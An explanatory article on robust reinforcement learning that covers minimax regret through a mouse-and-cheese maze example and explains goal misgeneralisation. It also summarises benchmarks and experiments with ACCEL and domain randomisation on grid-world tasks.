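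Agents trained for uncertain dynamics can sometimes handle a quite different disturbance. *DR-SAC* (2025) tested such a method by adding noise to the agent's observations. In a cart-pole task with substantial noise, it did over 75% better than two non-robust algorithms. In a lunar-landing task, however, an older robust algorithm did worse than its non-robust counterpart. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports returns at least as high as competing methods' as physical parameters moved away from their training values, except when the cart became much heavier and most methods failed.

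Newer benchmarks let researchers test these differences directly. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks with separate disturbances to observations, actions and the environment, at every step or once per episode. In one of its tests on HalfCheetah, performance fell faster with increasing noise when the noise appeared only after training. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated hands play the piano, can vary gravity and friction at every step or once per episode, but changes the hands' starting position only between episodes.

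### Hopeless levels and minimax regret

A designer can widen the uncertainty set to cover more disturbances, but worst-case return then becomes a poor guide. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze and loses 0.1 for searching. In one maze it can reach the cheese, and in another a wall blocks the way. The mouse can't tell the two mazes apart, so it must use the same policy in both.

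Regret measures how much a policy loses compared with the best policy for the particular model, or "level", that the agent is in:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret over all levels is smallest.

| Policy | Cheese within reach | Cheese walled off |
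|---|---|---|
| Search | Return 0.9, regret 0 | Return −0.1, regret 0.1 |
| Stay still | Return 0, regret 0.9 | Return 0, regret 0 |

The worst-case return is −0.1 for searching and 0 for staying still, so a robust planner stays still. The largest regret is 0.1 for searching and 0.9 for staying still, so a minimax-regret planner, which minimises its largest regret, searches.

If searching carried no penalty, both policies would have a worst-case return of 0, from the blocked maze. Nothing the mouse did in the other maze could raise this worst case, even if it could see which maze it was in. Both policies would also have zero regret in the blocked maze, so a minimax-regret comparison would depend only on the other maze, where the choice affects the return.

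Minimax regret can also fail to separate better policies from worse ones. Suppose the cheese in a third maze is behind one of two identical doors, and the mouse can open only one. Tossing a coin leaves a regret of 0.5, and no policy can guarantee less. The criterion then gives no reason to reduce regret below 0.5 in any other maze.

### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, if a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, it may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. Unlike in reward hacking, the training reward is correct, but the two goals seldom require different behaviour in the training levels.

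*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on the average return permits this error. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce this mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in every maze after training, the mouse may lose almost all of the return it could have earned.

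Their guarantee for minimax regret has a short proof:

1. The agent sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret everywhere.
2. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level.
3. Its average loss is at most $\varepsilon$ for any mix of those levels that it meets after training.

The proof assumes that training can include the levels that separate the two goals, and that the reward is correct in them.

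Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. One was the corner task, one had a dish that usually held the cheese, and one had keys that open chests. In the last, only chests gave a reward. Its training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, while its test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

The experiments compared domain randomisation with two methods that store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them. The simpler method can only replay levels that the generator has produced. The other, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of stored levels. All three methods keep each level fixed for a whole episode, so the uncertainty set has the same structure and only the choice of levels differs.

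In the corner and key tasks, domain randomisation learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of training levels separated the two goals. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner task with 1% of such levels. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

In the dish task, robustness also depended on the agent's inputs. The dish's position appeared in six input channels and the cheese's in only one. After the researchers reduced the dish to one channel, even domain randomisation became somewhat robust when separating levels were rare.

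In another experiment, the adversary chose levels with low return instead of high regret. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels it stored in the corner task were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary generated levels. The resulting agents performed badly even in ordinary levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the agents received too little reward to learn anything, so the failure may come from a lack of training signal as well as the worst-case criterion.

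The regret-based methods fell short of the theorem. Calculating exact regret requires the best possible return, which the researchers could compute only because the mazes were small. The practical version instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. If an agent has never opened more than one of three chests, the estimate treats opening one chest as the best possible result and misses the regret from leaving the other two closed. In the key task, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation.

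The adversary also needs to find the levels that separate the two goals. When these were very rare, the simpler method might never encounter enough of them to store. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a separating one, so ACCEL also failed when the generator produced no separating levels. A version whose edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests learned the right goal even without such levels from the generator.
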